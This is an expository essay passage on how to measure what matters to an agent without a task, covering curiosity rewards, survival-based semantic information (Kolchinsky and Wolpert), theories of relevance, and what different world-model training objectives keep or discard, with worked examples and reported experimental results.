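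The definition also explains why a curiosity reward can't distinguish a catastrophe from a harmless event. If the reward doesn't depend on what information is about, a fire gets the same reward as a fountain that is equally easy to predict. Adding a preference for fountains would solve the problem, but the reward would then depend on meaning.

### Borrowing people's sense of what is interesting

Some researchers now get the missing judgement from people. *OMNI* (2023) addresses open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring skills in a large, changing environment with no final goal. It assumes that many things an agent could learn aren't worth learning, and that nobody has managed to define or quantify what makes something worth learning. It proposes asking a foundation model, such as a large language model, which tasks are interesting. Because these models learn from huge amounts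 of human writing, they may have absorbed people's sense of what is worth exploring.

Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also generates the tasks and writes the code for their environments. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks and uses a small batch of related ones to generate the next. It then compares the new task with the most similar archived ones and uses a language model to determine whether it is interesting enough. The design imitates how researchers build on a few earlier papers and then check the literature to see whether their idea is new.

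The instructions to the language model explain "interesting" with examples such as novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile. An agent could estimate the first three by counting and comparing what it has seen, but there is no such formula for "worthwhile". Given a description of the two rooms, a language model would probably answer that learning to use the door is worthwhile and that memorising a thousand arbitrary colours is not. Most people would give the same answer, and the model could give it because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about doors.

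Relying on a language model's judgement implies that learnability is not enough, at least for now. It also means no longer relying only on the agent's own experience. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what an agent observes during its lifetime. A language model's judgement does not meet this definition, because it depends on what millions of people noticed and thought worth writing down.

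The concession is practical, since a concept can be hard to define even if it doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Some researchers are still looking for a reward that doesn't have to be borrowed from elsewhere. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that each existing reward fails in characteristic ways, but suggests that some could make up for one another's weaknesses. It also suggests giving artificial environments some of the constraints that living things face, such as a limited supply of energy. An agent that could run out of energy would have a reason to keep track of where to find more, even after it had nothing left to learn about its environment.

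## Meaning for a system that has to keep itself going

An agent that can run out of energy has something to lose even without a task. Perhaps, then, a state has meaning for a system when the system's continued existence depends on information about that state. This would distinguish the location of food from the colour of the lamp without asking what anyone wants. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) turned this idea into a definition that applies to any physical system, including a rock.

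### Scrambling what a system knows

A system can be correlated with many things that make no difference to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the whole correlation between a system and its surroundings *syntactic information*, and the part that affects the system's survival *semantic information*. To separate them, we proceed as follows:

1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y. Choose a time span and a starting probability distribution over the states of both.
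2. Choose a viability function V, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the time span.
3. Let the system and environment run, and calculate V.
4. Run them again from a start in which X and Y have the same probabilities as before but no correlation with each other. The resulting drop in V is the *viability value* of the information.
5. Try every way of scrambling only part of the correlation, by making some states of the environment indistinguishable to the system. Among the versions that leave V exactly the same, find the one that keeps the fewest bits. Those bits are the semantic information.

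Their viability function is the system's entropy with a minus sign, V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), so a system is more viable when its possible states are less spread out. They choose entropy because very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate they cite, an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms have about 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements for each one that makes a living bacterium. If a system has N possible states, of which M are viable, and its entropy is H bits, then roughly

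P(viable) ≤ (log₂N − H) / (log₂N − log₂M)

For example, if a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, 2¹⁰ of them viable, and an entropy of 55 bits, the chance that it is viable is at most about 45/90, or a half.

But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, since a body frozen solid could have low entropy too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that entropy doesn't track a system's identity, because a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They allow other viability functions, such as the probability that the system is in a viable state, which is easier to use in a small example.

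### A forager in the two rooms

Suppose an agent starts at D and dies unless it eats within two steps. The food is equally likely to be at any of the other six places, and the agent eats it on reaching the food's place or an adjacent one. The agent remembers where the food is and heads there. It has also memorised the lamp's arbitrary sequence of 1,000 colours.

With its memory intact, the agent always survives. If we scramble the memory completely, it heads for a random place. It still eats if the food is at L3 or R1, which are next to D, but otherwise it goes the wrong way half the time. It therefore starves in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of cases, so the viability value of its information is 1/3.

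The agent needs very little of this information. It can remember only which room the food is in and head for any place there. On the way it passes through L3 or R1, from which it can reach everything in the room. The semantic information is therefore 1 bit, left or right. The food's exact place adds 1.58 meaningless bits, and the lamp adds 1,000. Under curiosity, the agent had about fifteen times as much to learn from the lamp as from the building, but on this measure the lamp has no importance.

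Knowing which button burns down the building stays meaningful even when there is nothing left to learn about it, because an agent that mixed up the buttons might press the wrong one. But knowing about Williams's comet has no viability value if the comet will destroy the building whatever the agent does.

We can also use survival to rank events. Suppose the agent is in the left room, away from L2, with time to walk anywhere. If someone blocks the doorway, the agent starves whenever the food is on the right, which is half the time. If L2 disappears, the agent starves only when the food was there, which is one time in six. Blocking the doorway is therefore three times as important as losing L2. But if food only appeared in the left room, blocking the doorway wouldn't affect the agent's survival.

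Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a similar forager in a row of five places. It starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits. It can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places, and only 1.37 bits are semantic. If its target were random, the forager would starve in 24% of cases. Death adds 100 bits of entropy in this model, so we would expect the information to add about 24 bits of viability. The full calculation gives 22.1 bits.

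They also tried an agent that moves away from the food. Its information has a viability value of −13.7 bits because it would live longer if it had less. But it has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information as the food-seeker, because the definition counts bits that affect survival in either direction. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) shows more generally that counting bits is not enough to tell whether a system is using them well, by constructing controllers with identical information profiles but opposite effects.

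### How much a forager needs to know

Real sensors are imprecise, and *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much precision a forager needs. Its simulated agent crosses a plane at constant speed, burning fuel. When the agent detects food within a distance R, it turns towards the food, and it collects any food within a shorter distance r. The sensor has a random error of up to πη radians in either direction, so it is perfect at η = 0, and at η = 1 the agent sets off in a random direction. Each detection gives the agent log₂(1/η) bits about where the food is.

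The researchers ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and used the agent's expected lifetime as its viability. Lifetime hardly changed until the errors were large enough to make the agent miss. At distance R, an agent can be wrong by an angle of arcsin(r/R) and still pass close enough to collect the food. The threshold is therefore

log₂(π / arcsin(r/R)) bits

In the simulations, R was four times r, so the agent could be wrong by up to 14.5 degrees and needed about 3.6 bits per detection. Its lifetime fell sharply with less information than this and barely rose with more. This threshold was the same at different speeds and for four ways of searching, because it depends only on the ratio of r to R.

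Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) describe similar thresholds in other models in *The Physics of Life*, including one of a planet whose living things regulate its temperature. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) reports a related result, that modelled bacteria swimming towards food can survive as well as possible without maximising their mutual information with the environment.

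The threshold is not perfectly sharp. Even a small error makes the forager travel slightly farther, so it never lives exactly as long as it would with a perfect sensor. The bits above the threshold are therefore semantic too under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's strict definition, and a perfect sensor would provide infinitely many of them. To call these bits meaningless, someone has to decide that a slightly shorter life doesn't count as a loss.

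### A rock, a parent and a program

A rock can outlast any animal, but it doesn't use information to do so. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine swapping rocks between fields. The rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year, so their information has almost no viability value. If we swap birds that have hidden food for the winter, they can't find their stores and more of them die. This seems right, and it shows that things have meaning for a system only if it uses information to stay in existence, not just because it lasts a long time.

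An animal that dies for its offspring is a harder case. Suppose a bird attacks a snake when it hears its chicks' alarm calls, and the snake sometimes kills it. If we scrambled the calls, the bird would attack when no snake was there and would live longer. The calls therefore have a negative viability value for the bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe systems with negative values as behaving "pathologically", like a bacterium that swims away from food, but few people would call the bird's behavior pathological.

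One reply is to treat the whole family as the system, since the calls help the family survive. Another is to add goals besides survival. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, count survival, growth and replication among an organism's intrinsic goals. Either reply gives the right answer for the bird, but only by giving up the idea that a thing's own survival determines what has meaning for it, and neither helps with a person who dies for a stranger.

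With software that can be copied, it is unclear what has to survive. Suppose the forager in the two rooms is a robot controlled by a program. If the system is this one robot, its information about the food has a viability value of 1/3, as before. Now suppose the system is the program, and ten robots run it in ten separate buildings. With all their memories scrambled, the program disappears only if all ten robots starve, which has a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The viability value of the information is now almost zero, and a backup on a safe disk would make it exactly zero, even though each robot still needs to find its food.

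### The choices behind the measure

The program shows how much depends on where we draw the system's boundary. LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of the observer's description, and propose checking whether results hold when the boundary moves. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether something is an agent depends on a chosen frame of reference, though it doesn't define such frames mathematically.

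The value of information also depends on the time span considered. The forager at D is still alive after one step whatever it knows, so none of its information has any value over one step. Information has no value to human beings over 200 years either, because they will all be dead by then whatever they know. For people, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a span between a tenth of a second, about the fastest human reaction time, and a hundred years.

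If the starting distribution always puts the food at L1, there is nothing to scramble, so the agent has no semantic information about food, even though it would starve without it. Similarly, people need air to live but rarely need information about where to find it, because it is nearly everywhere. The definition therefore measures how much information matters to survival, which can be very different from how much the food or air itself matters.

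Kolchinsky and Wolpert's hurricane example also depends on this choice. They swap hurricanes between patches of warm Caribbean sea and find that the storms last about as long as before, so hurricanes seem to have little semantic information. But if the starting distribution also included calm air over cold water, scrambling would put some hurricanes over cold water, where they would die out sooner. A hurricane would then carry valuable information about the sea beneath it.

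Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices more objective by looking for the boundaries, time spans and distributions that give the most semantic information. That could be a good way to find things that use information to survive. But it would favour a creature that barely survives by staying constantly alert over one that is safe without doing so, and it is hard to see why the first creature's survival should matter more.

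The scientist also chooses the viability function, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert emphasise, though they hope it may be possible to derive one from the system's own dynamics. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, already describe it as an emergent property of those dynamics, for example the ability to avoid a "death-like attractor", a condition that the system falls into and doesn't leave. But we can't tell from the dynamics which attractor is death, because an agent that settles permanently beside an endless supply of food has also entered a condition it doesn't leave.

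### What a signal was selected to do

According to teleosemantics, meaning depends on a system's history. A frog snaps at small black spots because the spots its ancestors saw were usually flies, and frogs that caught flies had more offspring. On this theory, the spot in the frog's visual field means that a fly is there. In some versions, design and training also count as selection, so a fuel gauge's reading can mean that the tank is empty, since somebody built the gauge to track the fuel.

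Teleosemantics is attractive mainly because it explains mistakes. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the pellet causes the signal, but the signal still means "fly", so the frog is wrong. A theory based on correlation alone has trouble explaining the mistake, because the signal is correlated with both flies and pellets. Correlation also runs in both directions, whereas the frog's signal is about the fly and not the reverse.

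Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that teleosemantics makes meaning depend on the past, so it can't apply to a system that never went through selection. If an exact copy of a frog formed by chance, it would catch flies and stay alive as well as any other frog, but the theory implies that its signals would mean nothing. It also implies that if an ordinary frog were moved to a pond with only pellets, its signal would still mean "fly", even though the information no longer helped the frog. The viability measure gives the more plausible answer about the copy. Teleosemantics does better with the bird that attacks the snake, because selection favoured parents that responded to alarm calls.

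Teleosemantics is compatible with these results because it is a theory of what signals mean rather than what matters. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to importance. If we trained a network to report the lamp's colour, one of its signals would mean "red" because we had selected it for tracking red, but the colour would be no more important than before.

### Whether only living things find anything relevant

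Some researchers think that living things can find out what matters in a way that no program could. *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) presents *relevance realization*, an idea from cognitive science. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, including Vervaeke, 2024) applies it to all organisms, from bacteria to humans.

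Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of inference work only on well-defined problems, which the world doesn't present to an organism. The organism has to pick out what is relevant in its surroundings before it can follow any rule. In their view, an algorithm can't do this for itself because it needs a well-defined problem to start with. They conclude that making sense of the world is part of being alive and sets life apart from non-living matter.

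The first half of this argument is strong. The two-room example was well defined only because someone had already decided to include seven places and a lamp and to leave out the dust, the temperature and the colour of the walls. Watanabe's theorem also supports this half, since logic alone gives no reason to prefer one grouping of states to another.

It doesn't follow that only living things can find anything relevant. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient inherited a body that detects sugar, so natural selection had defined much of its problem in advance. If sugar can still be genuinely relevant to the bacterium, we need a reason why design or training couldn't make things relevant to a machine in the same way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's forager is a short computer program, and some of its information affects its survival while the rest doesn't.

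Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the forager doesn't really die, and that a programmer defined the food, the places and what counts as death. This is a fair criticism of a simulation, but not of every possible machine. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* notes that the viability measure could apply to synthetic cells that aren't alive but have to be kept away from chemical equilibrium. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes artificial agents whose behaviour depends on internal variables that they maintain themselves, as animals do with temperature and energy. A robot that had to find its own electricity and repair its own parts could really stop existing. If such a robot would still find nothing relevant, the reason can't be that it doesn't have to keep itself going.

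### Relevance as an answer to a question

In *Understanding Epistemic Relevance*, Floridi bases relevance on people's questions rather than on organisms' need for food. He defines information as relevant to someone to the extent that it accurately answers a question she might ask.

The difficulty is to say what "might ask" means. Suppose Mary has lost her job but hasn't heard about it yet. She isn't likely to ask whether she still has a job, but the news is obviously relevant to her. We could consider whether she would ask if she knew the answer, but then she would have no need to. Floridi's solution is to imagine telling her only that there may be some news about her job. The relevance of the information is then

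R = P(she would ask, if told there might be news) × P(the answer is adequate)

An adequate answer is accurate and precise. If there is a 90% chance that Mary would ask and an 80% chance that the answer is adequate, the relevance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If she is certain to ask anyway, the first factor is 1.

This works well for deciding what to tell people, but it leaves out how much is at stake. Someone waiting for a biopsy result and a football score would certainly ask about each if she heard there was news, so if both answers are adequate, both have a relevance of 1.

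Floridi considers the objection that the location of food is surely relevant to an amoeba, even though an amoeba can't ask questions. He replies that his account covers only agents that can understand and communicate meanings. He also suggests that evolution may have built simple questions into some organisms. A sunflower, for example, "asks" where the sun is, and the direction of the light is the answer. But he adds that this is just another way of describing a utility function, which leaves open where the utilities come from.

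He excludes computers for the same reason as amoebas, and says it would be "nothing short of a miracle" if they came to ask questions and judge the relevance of answers as well as people do. Language models now routinely ask sensible follow-up questions, so the ability to ask is no longer a good way to tell people from machines.

The account also seems circular, because it assumes a rational agent, and a rational agent presumably has to know what is relevant. Floridi answers that we can define a rational agent without mentioning relevance, as one that perceives, acts, prefers some outcomes to others and chooses what it expects to serve those preferences best. This removes the circularity but makes relevance depend on preferences, so Floridi's account is a form of desire-dependence, and Frankfurt could accept most of it.

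### Whether survival is a desire

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account doesn't require preferences. A bacterium has no desires in Frankfurt's sense, since it can't want to go on wanting anything, but some information still keeps it alive and other information doesn't. Survival is therefore not a kind of desire, and anyone who studies the bacterium can find out what it needs without wanting it to live.

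It is harder to justify measuring importance by survival rather than by some other outcome. We could just as easily define a "dissolution function" that rises as a system falls apart, and calculate which information helps it do so. For the agent that avoids food, this would change the value from −13.7 bits to +13.7 bits. The calculation would work equally well, so it doesn't show that lasting is better than falling apart.

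Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their choice by observing that an agent almost always has to exist to achieve anything else, so survival is part of nearly every utility function. This is a good reason for a robot without a task to look after its battery. But it is the same reason some states have more POWER than others, and it makes survival important because of goals the robot may have later.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a reason why world states matter that doesn't depend on later goals. An agent that has to maintain itself can succeed or fail at staying viable, so what happens to it is never neutral. This standard of success seems to belong to the agent, because the agent keeps itself in existence. A rock has no such standard because it does nothing to maintain itself.

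This makes survival a better starting point than curiosity or control, because it explains how something can go wrong *for* a system. But it shows only that the system has needs. Machines that repaired one another and searched for fuel but felt nothing would have plenty of semantic information. A fuel shortage could be a disaster for them and still be unimportant on Kahane's view, like the loss of XYZ's pebbles.

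Survival explains many desires, since animals that felt hunger and fear were more likely to live and reproduce. However, as with curiosity, knowing where a desire came from doesn't settle whether to act on it. Someone on hunger strike still feels hungry and knows that her survival depends on eating, but she may care more about something else. She isn't necessarily mistaken about what is important to her, as she would be if survival determined it.

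## What world models learned without a task keep and lose

An animal can learn its way around a place before it has any reason to go anywhere in particular. In 1929, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats run through a maze with no food in it for several days. When Blodgett then put food at the end, the rats made far fewer wrong turns from the next day on. They had evidently learned something about the maze on the unrewarded runs, an effect psychologists call latent learning.

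### Rats in a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran the best-known experiment on learning without reward. Their hungry rats made one run a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Some rats found food at the end every day, and some never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. Until then, these rats had made about as many errors as the ones that never found food. The day after their first meal in the maze, they made about as few as the rats that had found food from the start.

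The rats therefore learned a world model before they had a reward, and could use it as soon as the reward arrived. Their learning may not have been entirely without a goal, because they were hungry throughout and the experimenters lifted them out of the maze after each run. Being lifted out may have been mildly rewarding, since even the rats that never found food improved a little.

The experiment doesn't show that the rats ranked places before the food appeared. A rat that remembered all 14 choice points equally would have done just as well on the twelfth day as one that had paid special attention to a few.

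Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt later tested whether a rat's needs affect what it learns. They used a Y-shaped maze with water in one arm and food in the other. In one experiment, rats explored the maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. Later, hungry rats tended to choose the food arm and thirsty rats the water arm. In another experiment, the rats were thirsty whenever they explored. When the experimenters then made them hungry instead, the rats kept going to the water. They may have ignored the food while they were thirsty, in which case their thirst limited what they learned about the maze, or they may have known where the food was and gone to the water out of habit.

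### What each training objective keeps

A world model with limited capacity has to drop something, and its training objective determines what. One common objective is *reconstruction*. The model compresses a picture into a short code, rebuilds the picture from the code and tries to minimise

error = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value. Every pixel counts equally, so the model keeps whatever affects many pixels.

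Suppose a ceiling camera shows each place in the two rooms as one pixel, which is bright (1) if the agent is there and dark (0) otherwise. If all seven places are equally likely and the code doesn't record the agent's place, the best guess is 1/7 for each pixel, and the error is 6/7. If the lamp fills k pixels, all dark for red and all bright for green, leaving its colour out of the code adds k/4 to the error. When the lamp fills as few as four pixels, recording its colour therefore reduces the error more than recording the agent's place.

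In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a visual model to reconstruct game images without using any reward. It reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls of a shooting game but failed to reproduce the road tiles in a racing game, although the car earned points by driving over them. They suggested that training the model to predict rewards as well might make it focus on what the task needs, but warned that it might then need retraining for each new task.

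A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, doesn't rebuild pictures. It turns each picture into a code z and tries to predict the next code, minimising

error = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The model could reduce this error to zero by giving every picture the same code, so it needs an extra rule that keeps the codes spread out. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) treats this collapse to a single code as the central problem for such models when they learn without reward.

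Under that rule, a JEPA keeps what it can predict. Suppose it is trained on observations of an agent wandering through the two rooms, without data on the agent's choices, and can store only one number, with a variance of 1. If that number records the lamp's colour, the error is 1, because the next colour is random. The pattern that runs from 4 at L1 to −4 at R3 is much easier to predict, because its average after one step is 11/12 of its present value. Rescaled to a variance of 1, it gives an error of 1 − (11/12)², or about 0.16, so the model will store how far left or right the agent is. If the lamp alternated between red and green, its colour would be even easier to predict, and the model would store that instead, as with the information bottleneck.

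*Inverse dynamics* keeps what actions affect. The model sees the codes before and after an action and has to work out what the action was:

error = ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

Here h is a small network that predicts the action aₜ. Identifying a move in the two rooms requires information about where the agent ended up, so the code has to distinguish all seven places. The code can leave out the lamp's colour, because it doesn't help identify the move.

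These objectives determine which variables a model keeps, such as place or colour, which is different from ranking states. A code that perfectly records the agent's place treats the door (D) and L2 alike.

### One model for many later goals

Plan2Explore, an agent that Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, first explored without rewards, as Tolman's rats had. It controlled simulated bodies and planned how to reach situations where several copies of its model made different predictions. After exploring, it received rewards for the experience it had stored. It then learned several tasks inside its world model and did almost as well as an agent that had received the rewards from the start.

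The choice of test helped world models learned without a task. Islam and Huber (2026) point out in *TaskSense* that in standard benchmarks of this kind, the background stays still and the objects that matter for the task dominate the picture. A model that reproduces pixels will therefore keep those objects without any information about the task.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a test on real robot arms. The researchers first trained an encoder, the part of the model that turns pictures into codes, to predict the codes of missing parts in 22 million videos and images. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how a robot's actions change the codes, using less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings with no rewards and no labels for tasks or successes. To set a task, they showed the robot a picture of the goal, and it searched for actions whose predicted result had a code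 close to the goal's.

V-JEPA 2 controlled a robot arm in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. The arm always reached the intended position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded actions, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. A version of Cosmos, which generates video of the future, never completed the pick-and-place task in the one laboratory where it was compared. It also took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps on the pick-and-place task are large.

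This is strong evidence that one model can serve several goals without learning from a reward. But human aims still influenced it at several points:

- The researchers selected part of the video for its similarity to the training sets of four benchmarks, which raised average scores on visual tests by 1.4 points.
- The robot recordings came from people steering the arm by remote control.
- The model received the position of the robot's hand and gripper directly, so it didn't have to find them in the picture.
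- The researchers tried several camera positions and kept one that worked well.
- For picking up and placing an object, they provided pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal.

The encoder learned from what people chose to film, not from the robot's own experience, so it isn't grounded in the strict sense either.

Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, argue that general visual features contain too much detail for planning. A robot crossing a room, they say, needs to know the layout but not the colour of the walls. Their model, TC-WM, compresses the features of a frozen encoder and ties part of the result to proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joints and movements. They call a code z task-centric if it reveals the robot's present physical state sᵖ and predicts its future as well as the whole history would:

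p(sᵖₜ₊H | history, actions) = p(sᵖₜ₊H | zₜ, actions)

H is the number of steps ahead. The definition doesn't use a reward, but it assumes that what matters for a task is what affects the robot's body. It wouldn't require the code to include the lamp in the two rooms. It would also leave out the colour of the walls, even when the robot's job was to repaint them. In practice, TC-WM keeps some other information because it also has to reconstruct the original visual features.

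On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, TC-WM succeeded more often than DINO-WM, a similar model that predicts the frozen features without compressing them. On easier tasks it only matched the strongest competing model. TC-WM also did not fully separate the robot from the scenery. The 64 numbers in its code tied to proprioception explained 59% of the variation in the robot's physical state, while the other 192 explained 68%.

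The data also contained a good deal of information about the tasks. For each arm task, the model learned from 200 demonstrations by one skilled person. For three other tasks, Fu and colleagues used recordings of agents that had already learned from rewards, and they discarded episodes that scored too low. Rewards therefore helped determine the world model's training data, although the model was never given any.

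### Small objects on a still background

In 2026, several groups tested LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns its own encoder from scratch. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, found that it reached 98% success on PushT, where a disc pushes a large T-shaped block. They then built SLIM, a similar test with several small objects, and the same kind of model succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials.

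The model's code had lost the positions of everything that moved. Reading the pusher's position from the code gave an average error of 163 pixels, about the same as always guessing its average position. Under random actions, only 0.37% of the picture changed per step, compared with 0.64% in PushT. A model could therefore predict most of the next picture without encoding the pusher or the objects.

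Strohm and colleagues fixed much of this by adding inverse dynamics to the training. The encoder had to represent the pusher's position so that each action could be inferred, and the error in that position fell to 8.5 pixels. The objects' positions could also be read from the encoding, although the action alone doesn't determine them. Overall success rose to 35%, but mostly because the agent could now move the pusher itself to a target, which it did 99% of the time. It succeeded in 24% of the medium pushing tasks, barely more than the 20% from always moving in one well-chosen direction. It succeeded in 16% of the hard tasks, where ignoring the goal never worked.

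As a control, the researchers shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the pictures. The improvement disappeared, so it must have come from the information in the actions. Doubling the size of the objects didn't help the original model, because the pusher still rarely moved them. But when the researchers made the objects easier to push and the pusher larger and faster, 1.65% of the picture changed per step, and the original model succeeded 53% of the time. How much the model kept depended on how much of the picture the agent could change, even though the goal was always to move the right object.

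Inverse dynamics doesn't use the goal, but the training recordings came from a program that circled, nudged and pushed the objects, so its designers had already decided that the objects were worth touching. Strohm and colleagues also note that looking only one step ahead can miss things the agent controls. For example, it could miss a button that unlocks a door several steps later.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) also adds inverse dynamics to LeWorldModel to make it more robust. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the code to match physical positions and movements in the scene, though somebody has to choose which physical quantities to match. This improved on inverse dynamics alone in all four tests, and the full model succeeded every time in TwoRoom, a navigation test.

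Researchers disagree about whether reconstruction would protect small details better. *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026) compares LeWorldModel with a model for underwater salvage robots that also reconstructs what it sees and divides the scene into objects. Predictions of the gripper's joint angles from the salvage model's code had half the error (4.90 versus 9.81). The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction. But the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study of video models which found that prediction, not reconstruction, makes their codes informative about actions.

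### A random detail that decides the reward

Small objects at least respond when the agent pushes them. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a detail that the agent can neither control nor predict but needs to know, much like the lamp in our bet. Each picture was 12 × 12 pixels, with a corner patch randomly in one of two conditions. The agent earned a point if its action matched the patch. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with different objectives and checked whether a simple classifier could read the patch's condition from the code. Guessing would be right half the time.

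| Training objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 100% |
| JEPA | 51% |
| JEPA that sees the actions | 52% |
| Inverse dynamics, random actions | 52% |
| JEPA that also predicts reward | 100% |

Enlarging the ordinary JEPA's code from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised accuracy only from 51% to 56%. Reward labels helped much more, even when they were rare. Accuracy rose to 77% with labels on 2% of the transitions and to 100% with labels on 5%.

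Pendharkar argues that a JEPA drops the patch because it can't predict it. This fits a test in another environment, where a JEPA kept the same kind of detail perfectly once it stopped changing. But unpredictability can't be the whole explanation. In a version where the agent's own actions controlled the patch, the JEPA that received those actions as input could have predicted it, yet accuracy was still only 51%. The moving background may have offered so much predictable detail that the model gained little from encoding a small patch, much as LeWorldModel ignored Strohm and colleagues' small objects.

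The reconstruction model kept information about the patch equally well whether or not the patch was related to the reward. Only the model that predicted reward kept that information selectively, dropping it when the patch was unrelated to the reward.

Inverse dynamics also reached 100% when the recorded actions came from an agent that usually made the right choice. The patch was then the best clue to the action, because the action left no other trace in the picture. This wouldn't work in the two rooms, even if the recordings showed an expert betting on the lamp, because the model could identify each move from where the agent went, without using the colour.

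Pendharkar's experiments show that a detail can be visible, decisive and easy to store, yet still be missing from the code. All of the experiments used tiny artificial pictures, and the paper leaves open whether large pretrained models lose such details.

### Ignoring distractions

An agent with a reward can use it to separate what matters from what doesn't. The Denoised MDPs method (2022) sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it relates to reward, and treats only information that meets both conditions as useful. IFactor (2023) makes the same two distinctions but keeps everything relevant to reward, including what the agent can't control.

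An agent can safely ignore an uncontrollable event that adds a fixed number of points whatever the agent does. But in the bet that awards a point for leaving L1 when the lamp is green, the points depend on both the lamp's colour and the agent's action, so the agent needs to keep track of the colour.

Islam and Huber's TaskSense tries to remove distractions before they reach the encoder. It divides each picture into an eight-by-eight grid and learns how much of each square to let through. A penalty discourages it from letting through too much, and inverse dynamics keeps it from blocking what it needs to identify the agent's actions. The model reconstructs only the filtered picture. A reward still trains the agent's behaviour.

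TaskSense and DreamerV3, which reconstructs the whole picture, were both tested on six control tasks. With a different natural image behind the agent at every step, TaskSense scored an average of 490 and DreamerV3 scored 397. With a plain background, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. Most of TaskSense's advantage with changing backgrounds came from three tasks. On another task, balancing a pole, both methods scored less than a fifth of what they did with a plain background.

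For a simulated cheetah, TaskSense concentrated on the legs and mostly ignored the torso. That makes sense for running, but TaskSense might miss an obstacle ahead that the cheetah hasn't touched yet. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they use what predicts the agent's actions as a proxy for what matters for the task, and that the two can differ.

### Learning weights from behaviour

A robot that plans towards a goal picture must measure how far a predicted situation is from the goal. If every difference counts equally, the position of an irrelevant object can count as much as that of the object the robot is supposed to move. In *SWIM*, Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026) try to learn, without rewards, how much each difference should count. Of all these methods, theirs comes closest to a task-free measure of importance, although it ranks variables, not states.

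They start with a list of variables from a simulator, such as the height of a block and the angles of a robot's joints. Each variable k gets a weight gₖ between 0 and 1. A network sees the current state and the change in each variable multiplied by its weight, and tries to work out what action the robot took. A penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so a variable keeps a high weight only if changes in it help identify the action. The weighted distance between two states q and q′ is then

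D² = Σ gₖ (qₖ − q′ₖ)²

Hu and colleagues train the encoder so that distances between codes match these distances. On five simulated manipulation tasks, the learned weights raised the success rate by about one percentage point on average compared with equal weights, and the improvement was consistent across all five training runs. The largest gain on any one task was 6 points, using the best setting for that task. On the simplest task, moving a single cube, giving the encoder the human-written list of variables with equal weights raised success from 67.7% to 74.6%. Learning the weights raised it only to 75.9%.

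The method rejected irrelevant variables well. None of the 26 variables the researchers added from unrelated recordings received a weight above 0.31. But the ranking of the original variables depended on the strength of the penalty. One coordinate of the cube's position on the table started with the highest weight and fell below 0.5 under the strongest penalty shown, even though it would matter to anyone who wanted the cube in a particular spot.

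Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best available one. The limit has three terms, one of which is

R² Σ |gₖ − gₖ⁰|

Here gₖ⁰ is the task's weight on variable k, R is the largest difference from the goal in any variable, and both sets of weights add up to 1. This term is zero only if the learned weights match the task's.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms could switch the lamp, and one task depended only on the agent's place and another only on the colour. If the agent gave all the weight to place, the sum would be 0 for one task and 2 for the other. With equal weights, the sum would be 1 for both. No choice of weights can make the term zero for both tasks.

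The weights also depend heavily on the recorded behaviour. Changes in a block would help identify the robot's actions if it had spent all its recorded time pushing the block, but not if it had never touched it. The weights therefore reflect what the recorded actions affected, which is a good guide to a future task only if that task involves similar behaviour.

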